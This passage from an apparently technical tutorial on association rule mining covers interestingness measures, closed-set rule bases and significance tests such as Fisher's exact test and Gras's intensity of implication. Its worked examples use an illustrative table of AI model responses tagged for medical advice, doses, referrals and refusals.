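If two attributes each occur in only one of 1,000 responses, and it is the same response, the expected count is 0.001 and the lift is 1,000, compared with 3.54 for M ⇒ W. With 100 such attributes there are 4,950 pairs, and chance alone would produce about five such matches.

Several other measures also fail here. The pair has a confidence of 1, infinite conviction and an NPMI of 1, so the normalization in NPMI does not prevent the problem. Its adjusted residual is 31.6, higher than the 20.5 for M ⇒ W, but the usual interpretation of a residual assumes expected counts of at least about 5, so it does not apply here. Only leverage, at 0.001, puts the pair near the bottom of the list.

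The problem also arises with somewhat more common attributes. Hahsler and Hornik consider two unrelated sets of items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 purchases. The expected overlap is one purchase, but the chance of two or more is 0.264, and two give a lift of 2. In their simulated shop, 50 rules had a lift above 2 even after they discarded every pair with support below 0.1%. The rules with the highest lift also clustered just above the minimum support, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the list of top rules.

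They propose *hyper-lift*, which divides the observed count by a high percentile of the counts that chance would produce, instead of their average. In the 1% example, the 99th percentile is 4, so the two sets must occur together at least five times to score above 1. A simpler adjustment, which Hahsler lists as Laplace-corrected confidence, adds 1 to the number of responses that match both sides of the rule and 2 to the number that match the premise. The chance pair then scores 2/3 (0.67), lower than the 147/202 (0.73) for M ⇒ W.

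Ranking rules by leverage filters out most coincidences but also ranks rules about rare categories low. No rule involving an attribute with support p can have leverage above p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for D. A minimum leverage of 0.02 would therefore remove every rule about doses, however reliable.

### Is any one measure right?

When all the rules have the same conclusion Y, P(Y) is constant, so confidence, lift, conviction and divergence rank them in the same order. An analyst who only wants to know which prompts lead to refusals can use whichever of these measures is easiest to explain. The choice matters when the list mixes common and rare conclusions, or when the ranking should reflect how many cases the premise covers.

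Which rule is better can also depend on the purpose, as Hämäläinen and Webb show with a basket of 100 apples, 55 of them sweet. Sixty apples are red, including all the sweet ones. Forty are both red and big, all of them sweet. "Red ⇒ sweet" has the higher leverage (0.22 against 0.18), while "red and big ⇒ sweet" has the higher lift (1.82 against 1.67). The first rule is better for sorting the whole basket into sweet and bitter, and the second for picking apples that are sure to be sweet. Hämäläinen and Webb make no absolute recommendation, though they note that rules chosen for how well they sort the whole basket tend to hold up better in new data.

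Users' preferences also shift with the task. Kirchgessner and colleagues sorted 34 measures into six families and had two experienced retail analysts compare rankings without knowing which measure had produced them. For rules about customer groups, the analysts found the ranking by leverage unusable because its rules had such low confidence. But leverage was among their favourites for rules between products, once they could restrict the premise to the same category as the conclusion. The study had only two analysts and concerned supermarket marketing, not model behaviour, but safety teams' preferences probably vary by task too.

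In *DiSARM*, Liu and Kashima (2026) compared rule rankings on 3.3 million grocery orders. The top ten rules by lift averaged a lift of 73 and a support of 0.1%, right at the minimum they had set. The top ten by leverage averaged a lift of 2.5 and a support of 1.4%. Both lists passed a significance test on orders kept out of the search, so with this much data the high lifts were not due to chance. However, a language model asked to rate how surprising the rules were gave both lists the lowest possible score. None of these formulas measures whether a strong rule is worth knowing.

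There is little direct evidence about which measures recover true patterns. In *Objectively evaluating interestingness measures for frequent itemset mining*, Zimmermann complained that researchers had never tested methods for finding sets of items on data where they knew the real patterns. Kirchgessner and colleagues describe one such test for rules, which used program logs and the documented rules of a Java library. The measures that scored best came from the families that include lift and Fisher's exact test, but some measures closely related to lift did badly.

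### Which measure to report

Whatever the claim, it is worth publishing the number of responses with both X and Y, with X only, with Y only, and with neither, because readers can calculate every measure in this section from these four counts. For M ⇒ W, the counts are 146, 54, 60 and 740.

Confidence reported next to the overall rate is enough for a claim about what a model usually does, as in "73% of responses with medical advice send the user to a professional, against 20.6% of all responses." Divergence is the natural summary for a claim that a subgroup of prompts gets different treatment, provided the report names the comparison group. Leverage measures how many responses the association accounts for, so it suits decisions about what to fix first.

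To support a claim that one category contains another, researchers need to measure confidence in both directions and read the exceptions. Lift adds little. The two confidences are also the safest way to describe how closely two attributes go together when the number of responses with neither attribute is arbitrary, as it is when prompts come from whatever logs were available.

The adjusted residual is a reasonable first way to sort a long list of candidate rules with different conclusions, provided the expected counts are at least 5. An exact test should replace it when they are lower. Lift and NPMI are fine for describing rules that have already passed such a test, but ranking by either one alone will tend to put rules about the rarest attributes in the table at the top of the list.

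## Small sets of rules from which the others follow

Much of the list of rules is redundant, however an analyst ranks it. In the illustrative table, "D ⇒ W", "D and M ⇒ W" and "D ⇒ M and W" all have confidence 0.80, because in each case the confidence is the same 16 responses divided by the same 20. Four attributes allow 65 rules if the premise may be empty, and 12 of them are enough to work out the support and confidence of the other 53.

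### Why closed sets are enough

To *close* a set of attributes, we add every other attribute that all the responses with that set share, which leaves its support unchanged. Closing D adds M. Writing $\overline{X}$ for the closure of X, this gives

$$c(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{s(XY)}{s(X)} = \frac{s(\overline{XY})}{s(\overline{X})} = c(\overline{X} \Rightarrow \overline{XY})$$

The support is unchanged too. For example, D ⇒ W has the same support and confidence as MD ⇒ MDW. Every rule therefore has an equivalent from one closed set to another closed set containing it. Stumme, Taouil and colleagues use this fact in *Intelligent Structuring and Reducing of Association Rules with Formal Concept Analysis* to construct one basis for exact implications and another for partial ones.

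The illustrative table has nine closed sets. For each one, the last column below lists the closed sets immediately above it (those that contain it with no other closed set in between) and the confidence of the rule from the smaller set to the larger.

| Closed set | Support | Closed sets immediately above it, with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1,000 | M 0.20, W 0.21, R 0.06 |
| M | 200 | MW 0.73, MD 0.10 |
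| W | 206 | MW 0.71, RW 0.10 |
| R | 60 | RW 0.33 |
| MW | 146 | MDW 0.11 |
| MD | 20 | MDW 0.80 |
| RW | 20 | MDWR 0 |
| MDW | 16 | MDWR 0 |
| MDWR | 0 | |

### A basis for the exact implications

Many exact implications follow from shorter ones. Since D ⇒ M has no exceptions, "D and W ⇒ M" can't have any either. Duquenne and Guigues described the smallest complete set of exact implications in 1986. It has one rule for each *pseudo-closed* set. A set is pseudo-closed if it is not closed and contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-closed set inside it. This definition is recursive, so we have to start with the smallest sets and work upwards.

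The empty set, M, W and R are all closed, which rules them out. D is not closed and has no pseudo-closed set inside it, so it is pseudo-closed. DW and DR both contain D without containing its closure, MD, so neither qualifies. MR is the only other pair that isn't closed. No response has both M and R, so its closure is vacuously the set of all four attributes, and neither M nor R is pseudo-closed. That makes MR pseudo-closed. Every three-attribute set that isn't closed contains D without M, or contains MR without all four attributes, and so fails the test. The *Duquenne-Guigues basis* has one rule from each pseudo-closed set to the attributes that its closure adds:

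- D ⇒ M
- M and R ⇒ D and W

The second rule is vacuous. Stumme and colleagues adapt the basis to a minimum support and move such cases to a separate list of combinations that fall below it. With a minimum support of one response, the basis would be D ⇒ M, plus a note that M and R never occur together.

We can chain exact implications or add attributes to their premises, and the resulting rules are still exact. For instance, D ⇒ M means that any response with D and R has both M and R, so the second rule gives it all four attributes. No response has all four, so no response names a dose and refuses. However, the basis does not give the support of every exact rule. D and W ⇒ M follows from D ⇒ M, but we can't work out its support of 16 from the other rule's support of 20. For that we need the supports of the closed sets.

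### A basis for the partial ones

The *Luxenburger basis*, in the form that Stumme and colleagues give it, contains the rules between neighbouring closed sets. The illustrative table has ten of these with at least one supporting response. We can get any other partial rule by closing its two sides and multiplying confidences along a path between them. To find the confidence of "M ⇒ D and W", we can go through MD or through MW:

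$$\frac{20}{200} \times \frac{16}{20} = 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08$$

$$\frac{146}{200} \times \frac{16}{146} = 0.73 \times 0.11 = 0.08$$

The support of the intermediate set cancels, so every path gives the same answer. No factor is greater than 1, so a rule's confidence can't exceed that of any step on its path. To get all the partial rules with confidence of at least 0.7, an analyst therefore needs only three neighbouring pairs, M ⇒ W, W ⇒ M and "M and D ⇒ W".

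The ten rules are still partly redundant. M, MD, MDW and MW form a loop, and any three of its confidences determine the fourth. If we deleted "M and W ⇒ D", we could recover its confidence as 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.73 = 0.11. If we delete one rule from each loop until no loops remain, the seven rules left form a *spanning tree*, which connects the eight closed sets that occur in the table. We can still calculate the support of every other closed set by starting from the 1,000 responses at the empty set and multiplying or dividing by the confidences along the tree.

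The bases that Luxenburger originally proposed are trees of this kind. Recovering a missing rule from such a tree can require solving a system of equations, so Stumme and colleagues keep the larger version, which needs only multiplication. They also point out that users will never carry out long derivations in practice. Three extra rules are acceptable in a list that people will read.

### Confidence does not chain

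The multiplication above works because the premise of each step includes everything established so far. The step after M ⇒ D is therefore "M and D ⇒ W". Using D ⇒ W instead would also give the right result in this table, but only because D ⇒ M is exact.

A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C can both have high confidence while A ⇒ C has confidence 0. Suppose we removed the 40 illustrative refusals that don't mention a professional. R ⇒ W would become exact, since all 20 remaining refusals send the user to a professional. W ⇒ M would still have confidence 0.71, but R ⇒ M would have confidence 0, because no refusal gives medical advice. The 20 refusals are all exceptions to W ⇒ M, but they are a small part of the 206 responses with W. Adding more responses with both W and M would bring the confidence of W ⇒ M as close to 1 as we liked without changing that of R ⇒ M.

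This matters to anyone who draws an arrow for each strong rule and reads the result as a hierarchy of categories. In this example, the arrows would put refusals under referrals and referrals under medical advice, implying that refusals are mostly medical advice when none of them are. As Balcázar notes, a partial rule followed by an exact one is safe. If 30% of responses to some kind of prompt name a dose and D ⇒ M is exact, at least 30% give medical advice. But an exact rule followed by a partial one guarantees nothing. The simplest precaution is to calculate the confidence of A ⇒ C directly, which takes one division.

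Two other inferences from exact logic also fail for rules with exceptions. First, adding an attribute to the premise can lower a rule's confidence, even to 0. W ⇒ M has confidence 0.71, but "W and R ⇒ M" has confidence 0. Second, combining the conclusions of two rules with the same premise can give a rule with lower confidence than either. If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C each have confidence 0.8, then 20% of the responses with A lack B and 20% lack C. These may be different responses, so "A ⇒ B and C" is guaranteed a confidence of only 0.6.

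### When one rule makes another redundant

An analyst may only want to know which rules reach a threshold, without recovering each exact confidence. Balcázar calls a rule redundant, given another, if its confidence is at least as high as the other's in every possible table. Leaving aside trivial rules whose conclusion is already in the premise, X₁ ⇒ Y₁ makes X₀ ⇒ Y₀ redundant exactly when

$$X_1 \subseteq X_0 \quad \text{and} \quad X_0Y_0 \subseteq X_1Y_1$$

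If both conditions hold, X₀ ⇒ Y₀ has at least as many supporting responses as X₁ ⇒ Y₁ and at most as many responses that satisfy its premise, so its confidence can't be lower. If either condition fails, Balcázar shows how to construct a table in which X₁ ⇒ Y₁ has confidence close to 1 and X₀ ⇒ Y₀ has confidence close to 0. Allowing X₀ ⇒ Y₀ to have a somewhat lower confidence wouldn't make any more rules redundant, because the two confidences can differ by almost 1.

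Deleting attributes from a rule's conclusion, or moving them into its premise, gives a rule that the original makes redundant. For example, "D ⇒ M and W", with confidence 0.80, makes D ⇒ M, D ⇒ W, "D and M ⇒ W" and "D and W ⇒ M" redundant. A rule is *representative* at a threshold if it reaches the threshold and no other rule that reaches it makes the rule redundant. Seven illustrative rules with at least one supporting response reach 0.7, and three of them are representative: M ⇒ W, W ⇒ M and "D ⇒ M and W". Other researchers had already defined representative rules, and Balcázar proved that no complete basis for this kind of redundancy can be smaller than the set of these rules.

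With this smaller set, a reader can tell from "D ⇒ M and W" that D ⇒ M has confidence of at least 0.80, but not whether it has no exceptions, which matters when asking whether one category contains another. Balcázar's second basis keeps the exact implications separate and uses them to remove more of the partial rules. At a threshold of 0.7, it has four rules instead of three: the exact rule D ⇒ M and the partial rules M ⇒ W, W ⇒ M and "M and D ⇒ W".

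At a threshold of 0.85, by contrast, the second basis is smaller. Only D ⇒ M and "D and W ⇒ M" reach the threshold, and both are representative because the redundancy test cannot take into account that D ⇒ M is exact. The second basis needs only D ⇒ M. Balcázar saw the same pattern in benchmark data, where separating the exact rules gave fewer rules in total at high thresholds and often more at low thresholds.

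Lowering the threshold can shrink a basis. At 0.8, "D ⇒ M and W" qualifies and replaces both rules that were representative at 0.85. The number of rules in a basis is therefore a poor measure of how regular a model's behaviour is.

### When several rules together imply another

Two partial rules can occasionally imply a third that neither implies alone. Balcázar's example starts from "A ⇒ B and C" and "A ⇒ B and D", where the letters stand for any four attributes. If both have confidence of at least γ, and γ is at least 1/2, then so does "A, C and D ⇒ B". To see why, consider the responses with A. Let a be the number that also have B, C and D, and let b be the number with C and D but not B. Let c be the number with B and C but not D, and d the number with B and D but not C. The two premises give

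$$a + c \ge \gamma(a+b+c+d), \qquad a + d \ge \gamma(a+b+c+d)$$

Adding these, and using the fact that 2γ is at least 1, we get

$$2a + c + d \ge 2\gamma(a+b) + c + d$$

So a is at least γ(a + b), which means that "A, C and D ⇒ B" has confidence of at least γ. Below a threshold of 1/2, two rules never combine in this way. *Quantitative Redundancy in Partial Implications* (Balcázar, 2015) describes an extension to any number of premises but reports finding no real case of it in several tests on standard benchmark datasets. Comparing rules one pair at a time therefore seems to miss very little.

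Borchmann (2012), in *Deciding Entailment of Implications with Support and Confidence in Polynomial Space*, solved a more general problem in which every rule has a minimum support as well as a minimum confidence. The method treats the share of responses with each exact combination of attributes as an unknown. These are the quantities that the rows of the illustrative table list. Each known rule then becomes a pair of linear inequalities, and two optimization problems test the candidate rule A ⇒ B. One finds the lowest possible support of A, since Borchmann measures a rule's support by its premise alone. The other finds the lowest possible value of

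$$s(AB) - c \cdot s(A)$$

where c is the confidence required and s is a share of all responses. The candidate follows if the first minimum reaches the required support and the second is not negative.

Four attributes give 16 unknowns, and 20 give more than a million. Borchmann proved that a computer can nevertheless decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. The calculation may still take a very long time.

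Minimum supports can partly restore chaining. Suppose that A ⇒ B is exact, that at least half of all responses have A, and that B ⇒ C has confidence of at least 0.73. Then at most 27% of all responses have B without C. Even if all of these have A, at least 23 of every 50 responses with A also have C, so A ⇒ C has confidence of at least 0.46. The guarantee disappears if A covers less than 27% of responses, so this argument doesn't help with categories as rare as D, at 2%.

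### Confidence boost

A rule can be irredundant and still add very little. Balcázar (2011), in *Formal and Computational Properties of the Confidence Boost of Association Rules*, measures how much a rule adds by comparing it with its strongest competitor. Competitors have the same premise or a smaller one, and the same conclusion or a larger one:

$$\beta(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{c(X \Rightarrow Y)}{\max\, c(X' \Rightarrow Y')}, \qquad X' \subseteq X,\; Y \subseteq Y'$$

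The maximum covers every such rule except X ⇒ Y itself, provided that it reaches the minimum support. The strongest competitor of M ⇒ W is the rule with an empty premise, so its *confidence boost* is 0.73/0.206 = 3.54, the same as its lift. "M and D ⇒ W" has to compete with M ⇒ W, and its boost is only 0.80/0.73, or about 1.10. (This uses a variant that ignores competitors with the same closed sets, such as D ⇒ W.)

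A boost below 1 means that some simpler or more informative rule has higher confidence. The negative dependency "W ⇒ does not refuse" has a boost of 0.90/0.94, or 0.96, so even the mildest threshold would remove it.

In US census data, with a minimum support of 5% and a minimum confidence of 90%, Balcázar found 817 representative rules. Of these, 308 had a boost of at least 1, 17 had at least 1.05, and 7 had at least 1.10. Filtering by boost removed a much smaller share of the rules from a table of fossil sites and the species found at them. With a minimum support of 0.3% and a minimum confidence of 70%, 1,842 of 3,368 rules had a boost of at least 1.3.

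Boost is the wrong filter for finding categories that contain others. D ⇒ M has a boost of only 1.25 by the formula above, because "D ⇒ M and W" has confidence 0.80. A threshold of 1.3 would therefore remove the rule, even though how often the model adds a referral doesn't affect whether naming a dose is a kind of medical advice.

### Sizes found in practice

A basis shrinks the set of rules more when the attributes are closely related. The largest reduction that Stumme and colleagues report comes from a census table with many overlapping attributes. At a minimum support of 90%, the table had 52,035 exact rules, which the Duquenne-Guigues basis reduced to 15. It also had 2,053,896 partial rules with confidence of at least 90%, which the Luxenburger basis reduced to 4,089. In synthetic shopping data, where attributes overlapped much less, the Luxenburger basis reduced 16,269 partial rules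 to 3,511, and there were no exact rules.

Balcázar's smallest bases compress the rules further. For Connect, a standard benchmark of game positions, they reduced 3,640,704 rules to 222 partial rules and 14 exact ones. But that comparison used a low confidence threshold, and Balcázar warns that the representative rules at such thresholds are mostly statements about how common certain sets are.

Hanika, Marx and Stumme (2019), in *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata*, used tables that look more like those in an audit of model outputs, with noisy data and columns chosen by hand. Wikidata is a public database that volunteers edit. Each row was an item, such as a person or a spacecraft, and each column recorded whether the item had a certain kind of entry, such as "mother" or "award received". With a minimum support of 0.01% and a minimum confidence of 60%, the Luxenburger bases for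 five tables, each covering a single subject, ranged from 4 to 11,359 rules.

Two broader tables of about 45,000 items each produced bases of 359,745 rules (about eight per item) and 293,038 rules. Hanika and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of columns. The broader tables used common properties whether or not they were related, so many rules linked unrelated subjects. A table of model outputs with thousands of columns from a sparse autoencoder would probably have the same problem. Splitting the columns by topic before the search should help more than any choice of basis.

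The cutoff for marking an attribute as present also affects the number of closed sets. *The Geometric Structure of Topic Models* (Hirth and Hanika, 2024) converts a model's scores for 22 research topics into yes/no attributes of machine learning papers. For papers from the NeurIPS conference, the table had 2,366 closed sets with a cutoff of 0.1, 405 with 0.2 and 22 with 0.5.

Computing the exact basis is difficult. Hanika and colleagues needed about five hours on a large server for tables with around 100 columns, and they warn that 200 may be too many for affordable hardware. As an alternative, they describe the *probably approximately correct* basis. The analyst chooses an error tolerance and a probability, and the algorithm returns a set of exact rules that stays within that tolerance with that probability. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the table and of the resulting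 basis. "Correct" here means faithful to the table, so the guarantee doesn't extend to responses that the analyst hasn't collected.

### What one exception can do

The exact basis is fragile. Suppose we add the reply about swimming-pool chlorine to the illustrative table, with D as its only attribute. D ⇒ M now has an exception, so it leaves the Duquenne-Guigues basis, and D becomes a closed set. The new basis has three rules:

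- D and W ⇒ M
- D and R ⇒ M and W
- M and R ⇒ D and W

The last two are vacuous. The first could easily mislead, because it wrongly suggests that naming a dose counts as medical advice only when the response also sends the user to a professional. W is in the premise only to exclude the chlorine reply, which lacks it. Among the partial rules, the change to D ⇒ M appears only as a small fall in its confidence, to 0.95.

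With more columns, one exception can add many more rules to the basis. Balcázar (2011) searched the census data for exact rules with at least 5% support. The rule "husband ⇒ male" did not qualify because one of the 32,561 records lists a husband as female. The basis contained 71 longer rules, each with "husband" and something else in the premise and "male" in the conclusion. The extra attributes served only to exclude that record, which may well be a data entry error. In a table of model outputs, one wrong label could have the same effect. A safer method is to set the confidence threshold slightly below 1, so that the short rule qualifies, and to use a boost threshold slightly above 1 to remove the longer ones.

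Rules that have no exceptions can also reflect noise. Hanika and colleagues found an exact rule that anyone with a recorded godparent and a recorded partner also has a recorded sibling. It holds for all seven people it covers, in a table of 306,908 entries, but the researchers note that it isn't true of families in general. Even if the seven were a random sample, a true exception rate of up to about 35% would be compatible with seeing no exceptions. Many exact rules have no supporting rows. Only 17 of the 280 rules in the basis for awards had any, and none of the 27 in the basis for dates and durations did.

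A basis is a lossless summary of the table, so it also preserves the table's coincidences. Even a minimal basis must keep any rule that no other rule implies, and rules that hold by chance are often of this kind. However short the final list is, any significance test still has to account for all the candidate rules that were searched to produce it.

Exceptions to a rule can reveal missing data. In the mathematics table, 88.8% of items with an "input set" and a "domain" also had a "codomain". The only exception was the entry for inverse functions, where an editor had left the codomain out.

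### Choosing rules by description length

An analyst who is willing to lose information can look for the few rules that explain the most. The *minimum description length* principle makes this precise by treating rules as a way to compress data. The analyst adds the bits needed to write down the rules to the bits needed to write down the data given the rules, and chooses the set of rules with the smallest total. A rule is kept only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to write down the rule.

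In the illustrative table, recording which responses have W takes about 734 bits if only the overall rate of 20.6% is known. Using separate rates for responses with and without medical advice saves 258 bits, leaving 476. Among the responses without medical advice, separating refusals from the rest saves another 28 bits. Separating the responses that name a dose from other medical advice saves only 0.4 bits, fewer than it takes to write down any rule. The method would therefore keep M and probably R as predictors of W and drop D, even though D ⇒ W has the highest confidence of the three rules.

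An earlier paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), applied this principle to classifiers. Its algorithm, PREMISE, takes inputs marked by whether the classifier handled them correctly and looks for the combinations of words that best account for the marks. The paper compares PREMISE with more than ten other methods on synthetic data with known patterns. Some of the other methods failed to finish within 12 hours, and the remaining seven did poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when only a few were real.

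PREMISE found that a model answering questions about pictures tended to be wrong when a question contained both "how" and "many", which suggested that it was weak at counting. It also found word combinations associated with answers that were correct for bad reasons. For example, questions about who took a photo nearly always had the answer "photographer" in that dataset. In a separate test, a system that picks out names in text improved significantly more after further training on examples chosen with the patterns than after training on random examples.

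The models in the picture study date from 2016 and 2019, and the outcome was a single right-or-wrong mark. An analyst could use a column such as R in the same way, to look for the prompt features that best account for refusals. Unlike a basis, the result would not let anyone recover the rules it left out. PREMISE also searches heuristically, because there are far too many possible pattern sets to check, so if a pattern is missing from its output, that is only weak evidence that it is missing from the data.

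## Testing a single rule

A basis includes rules that reflect coincidences in the table, so its rules still need testing. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement about the wider population that the analyst hopes to reject. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the rule is false. Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less, which is reasonable for one rule chosen in advance but far too lenient for the best of thousands of rules.

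The rule D ⇒ W holds for 16 of the 20 illustrative responses that name a dose, but it can be doubted for three reasons. Naming a dose and referring the user to a professional may be unrelated. They may be related, but the rule's true confidence may be too low to rely on. Or the model may refer users at much the same rate whenever it gives medical advice, whether or not it names a dose. Each doubt is a null hypothesis with its own test, and the data are strong enough to reject only the first.

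### Are the two sides unrelated?

Suppose we dealt the 206 W labels at random among the 1,000 illustrative responses. The 20 responses that name a dose would receive 4.12 of them on average. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability that they would receive at least as many as they actually have:

$$p = \sum_{i=s(XY)}^{\min(s(X),\,s(Y))} \frac{\binom{s(X)}{i}\binom{n-s(X)}{s(Y)-i}}{\binom{n}{s(Y)}}$$

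The numerator counts the ways to assign the labels so that exactly i of them go to responses with X, and the denominator counts all the ways to assign them. For D ⇒ W, the sum runs from 16 to 20, and p is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Swapping the two sides of a rule doesn't change the test, so W ⇒ D has the same p-value.

The adjusted residual gives an approximate version of this test, but its p-values can be too small. For R ⇒ W the residual is 2.5, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006. Fisher's test gives about twice that, 0.012, even though every expected count is above the usual minimum of 5. Hämäläinen and Webb report that in cross-validation experiments, some rules selected by the chi-squared statistic did not hold in the test data at all. Fisher's test was much more reliable, and they recommend it as a first choice.

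### Is the confidence high enough?

To show that a rule is dependable, we need to reject the hypothesis that its true confidence is at most some level c. A tiny p-value against independence is not enough.

The test for this is older than association rules. In 1966 Petr Hájek and two colleagues introduced GUHA (General Unary Hypotheses Automaton), a method that generates every hypothesis of a given form and reports the ones that the data support. Hájek (2003), in *Briefly on the GUHA method of data mining*, points out that one of its rule types, "founded implication", requires a minimum number of supporting cases and a minimum confidence. Agrawal and colleagues later reinvented it almost exactly. Founded implication describes only the table. For claims about the population, GUHA has *lower critical implication*, which holds if

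$$\sum_{i=s(XY)}^{s(X)} \binom{s(X)}{i} c^i (1-c)^{s(X)-i} \le \alpha$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at least s(XY) successes among the responses with X if the true confidence were exactly c, and α is the significance level, usually 0.05.

For D ⇒ W and a c of 0.9, the sum is 0.957, so the rule fails, as it had to with an observed confidence of only 0.80. The R code *guha association measures* includes the mirror-image test, "upper critical implication", which gives 0.13 here, so the 20 responses do not show that the true confidence is below 0.9 either.

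A rule can also reach a confidence threshold in the table without strong evidence that its true confidence exceeds that threshold. M ⇒ W and D ⇒ W both reach γ = 0.7, but tests of the hypothesis that the true confidence is at most 0.7 give p-values of 0.20 and 0.24, respectively.

Instead of testing one level, we can look for the value of c at which the sum equals 0.05. This is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the confidence. When a rule has no exceptions, only one term of the sum is left, and the bound is

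$$c = \alpha^{1/s(X)}$$

For D ⇒ M this is 0.05 to the power 1/20, or 0.86. All 20 responses that name a dose also give medical advice, but the data are compatible with up to 14% of such responses not giving it. The textbook margin of error based on the normal distribution would be zero, which is wrong. It would take 59 responses without an exception to raise the bound above 0.95. If D ⇒ M is true by definition, no test is needed.

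| Rule | Responses | p against independence | 95% lower bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M ⇒ W | 146 of 200 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.67 |
| D ⇒ M | 20 of 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.86 |
| D ⇒ W | 16 of 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.60 |
| R ⇒ W | 20 of 60 | 0.012 | 0.23 |

M ⇒ W has by far the smallest p-value, mainly because its premise covers 200 responses. D ⇒ M has the highest lower bound.

Some researchers have used the same binomial sum to test independence, with the overall rate of the conclusion in place of c. Hämäläinen and Webb advise against this for comparing rules, because it uses only the responses with the premise. In their example, 50 of 100 rows have attribute A. One premise covers 30 rows, all with A, and another covers 60 rows, including all 50 with A. The binomial test gives the narrower premise a lower p-value, 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ against 8 × 10⁻⁸. Fisher's test gives the broader one a much lower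 p-value, 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ against 2 × 10⁻¹², because it also uses the rows outside each premise, and none of the rows outside the broader premise have A.

### Does the rule improve on a simpler one?

Suppose "pregnant ⇒ oedema" is a real regularity. Then "pregnant and works as a data miner ⇒ oedema" will also have high confidence and a small p-value against independence, although the occupation contributes nothing. *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) uses this example to define *unproductive* rules, where removing some attribute from the premise would leave the true confidence unchanged. A rule is *productive* if every attribute in its premise raises the confidence. Checking that each attribute raises the observed confidence isn't enough to identify productive rules, because an irrelevant attribute raises it by chance about as often as it lowers it, so nearly half of all unproductive rules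 could pass.

Webb's solution is to apply Fisher's test only to the responses that satisfy the simpler premise. To compare "M and D ⇒ W" with M ⇒ W, we take the 200 illustrative responses that give medical advice. Referrals appear in 16 of the 20 that name a dose and 130 of the 180 that don't. If the dose made no difference, we would expect 14.6 referrals among the 20, and the probability of 16 or more would be 0.33. There is therefore no good evidence that naming a dose matters once the response gives medical advice, but this doesn't show that the dose is irrelevant. The two-sided 95% interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 0.56 to 0.94, so naming a dose could make referrals considerably more or less common than the 72% seen in medical advice without a dose.

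A premise with k attributes has 2^k − 1 simpler versions. To save computation, Webb compares the rule only with the versions that drop one attribute and with the empty premise.

A program that follows this procedure literally would accept D ⇒ W. The rule's premise has only one attribute, so the only simpler version has an empty premise, and the program would never compare the rule with M ⇒ W. Closing the premise first would solve the problem here, since it turns D into "M and D".

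More generally, Hämäläinen and Webb call a rule *specious* if its dependency vanishes or reverses once we hold some other attribute fixed, whether or not that attribute appears in the rule. Birch's exact test checks for this by comparing responses separately with and without the other attribute, then combining the two comparisons. Every response with D also has M, so only the responses with M contribute here, and p is again 0.33. M can therefore account for D ⇒ W. D can't account for M ⇒ W, because among the 980 responses that name no dose, 72% of those with medical advice send the user to a professional, against 7.5% of the rest.

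Even a significant improvement may not be a reason to prefer the longer rule. In the example with 100 rows, the narrower premise is a special case of the broader one and raises confidence from 0.83 to 1, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴. But 20 of the 70 rows outside the narrower premise have A, while none of the 40 outside the broader one do, and that difference has a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The longer rule is worth keeping for someone who wants to know when A is certain, but Hämäläinen and Webb would discard it as superfluous for predicting A across the whole table.

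### Tests that count exceptions

Another family of tests starts from the responses that break a rule. Régis Gras developed the *intensity of implication* in the 1970s for research on mathematics teaching, where a typical question is whether pupils who solve one problem almost always solve another. Let e be the number of exceptions to X ⇒ Y, and ê the number expected under independence:

$$e = s(X) - s(XY), \qquad \hat{e} = \frac{s(X)\,(n - s(Y))}{n}, \qquad q = \frac{e - \hat{e}}{\sqrt{\hat{e}}}$$

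The intensity is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds q. It is close to 1 when there are surprisingly few exceptions. Gras defined it only for rules whose premise is no more common than their conclusion.

For D ⇒ W, independence predicts 15.88 exceptions and there are 4, so q is −2.98 and the intensity is 0.9986. The corresponding p-value is 1 − 0.9986 = 0.0014, about 100,000 times the one from Fisher's test. The difference comes from the denominator of q, the square root of ê, which is the standard deviation of a Poisson count. A Poisson count has no upper limit, but 20 responses can't produce more than 20 exceptions. With all the totals fixed, the standard deviation is about 1.8, not the 4.0 that the formula uses. The two tests agree better when the conclusion is common and exceptions are rare.

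Lallich, Lenca and Vaillant (2005), in *Variations autour de l'intensité d'implication*, separate descriptive measures, which depend only on the proportions in a table, from statistical ones, which also grow with the table's size. Intensity is a statistical measure. R ⇒ W has an intensity of 0.87 in the illustrative table. In a table ten times as large with the same proportions, its intensity would be 0.9998, though its confidence would still be a third. In large tables nearly every positive dependency scores close to 1, so intensity can no longer be used to rank them. *Foundations of the implicative statistical analysis and their extensions for data mining* introduces a version for large datasets that also uses entropy, which is low when nearly all the cases agree.

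Biologists use a similar statistic to find relations between genes. In *Boolean implication networks derived from large scale, whole genome microarray datasets*, Sahoo, Dill and colleagues (2008) classed each gene's activity in a sample as high or low, so any two genes divide the samples into four quadrants. A nearly empty quadrant indicates an implication. For example, if very few samples have A high and B low, then "A high ⇒ B high". *CANDiT*, a study of colorectal cancer, lists six types of relation. Four have a single sparse quadrant. In the other two, a pair of diagonally opposite quadrants is sparse, which makes the genes either equivalent or opposite.

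The *sparse-quadrant test* has two parts. The statistic S is Gras's q with the sign reversed, and the error rate is the average of two proportions:

$$S = \frac{\hat{e} - e}{\sqrt{\hat{e}}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e}{s(X)} + \frac{e}{n - s(Y)}\right)$$

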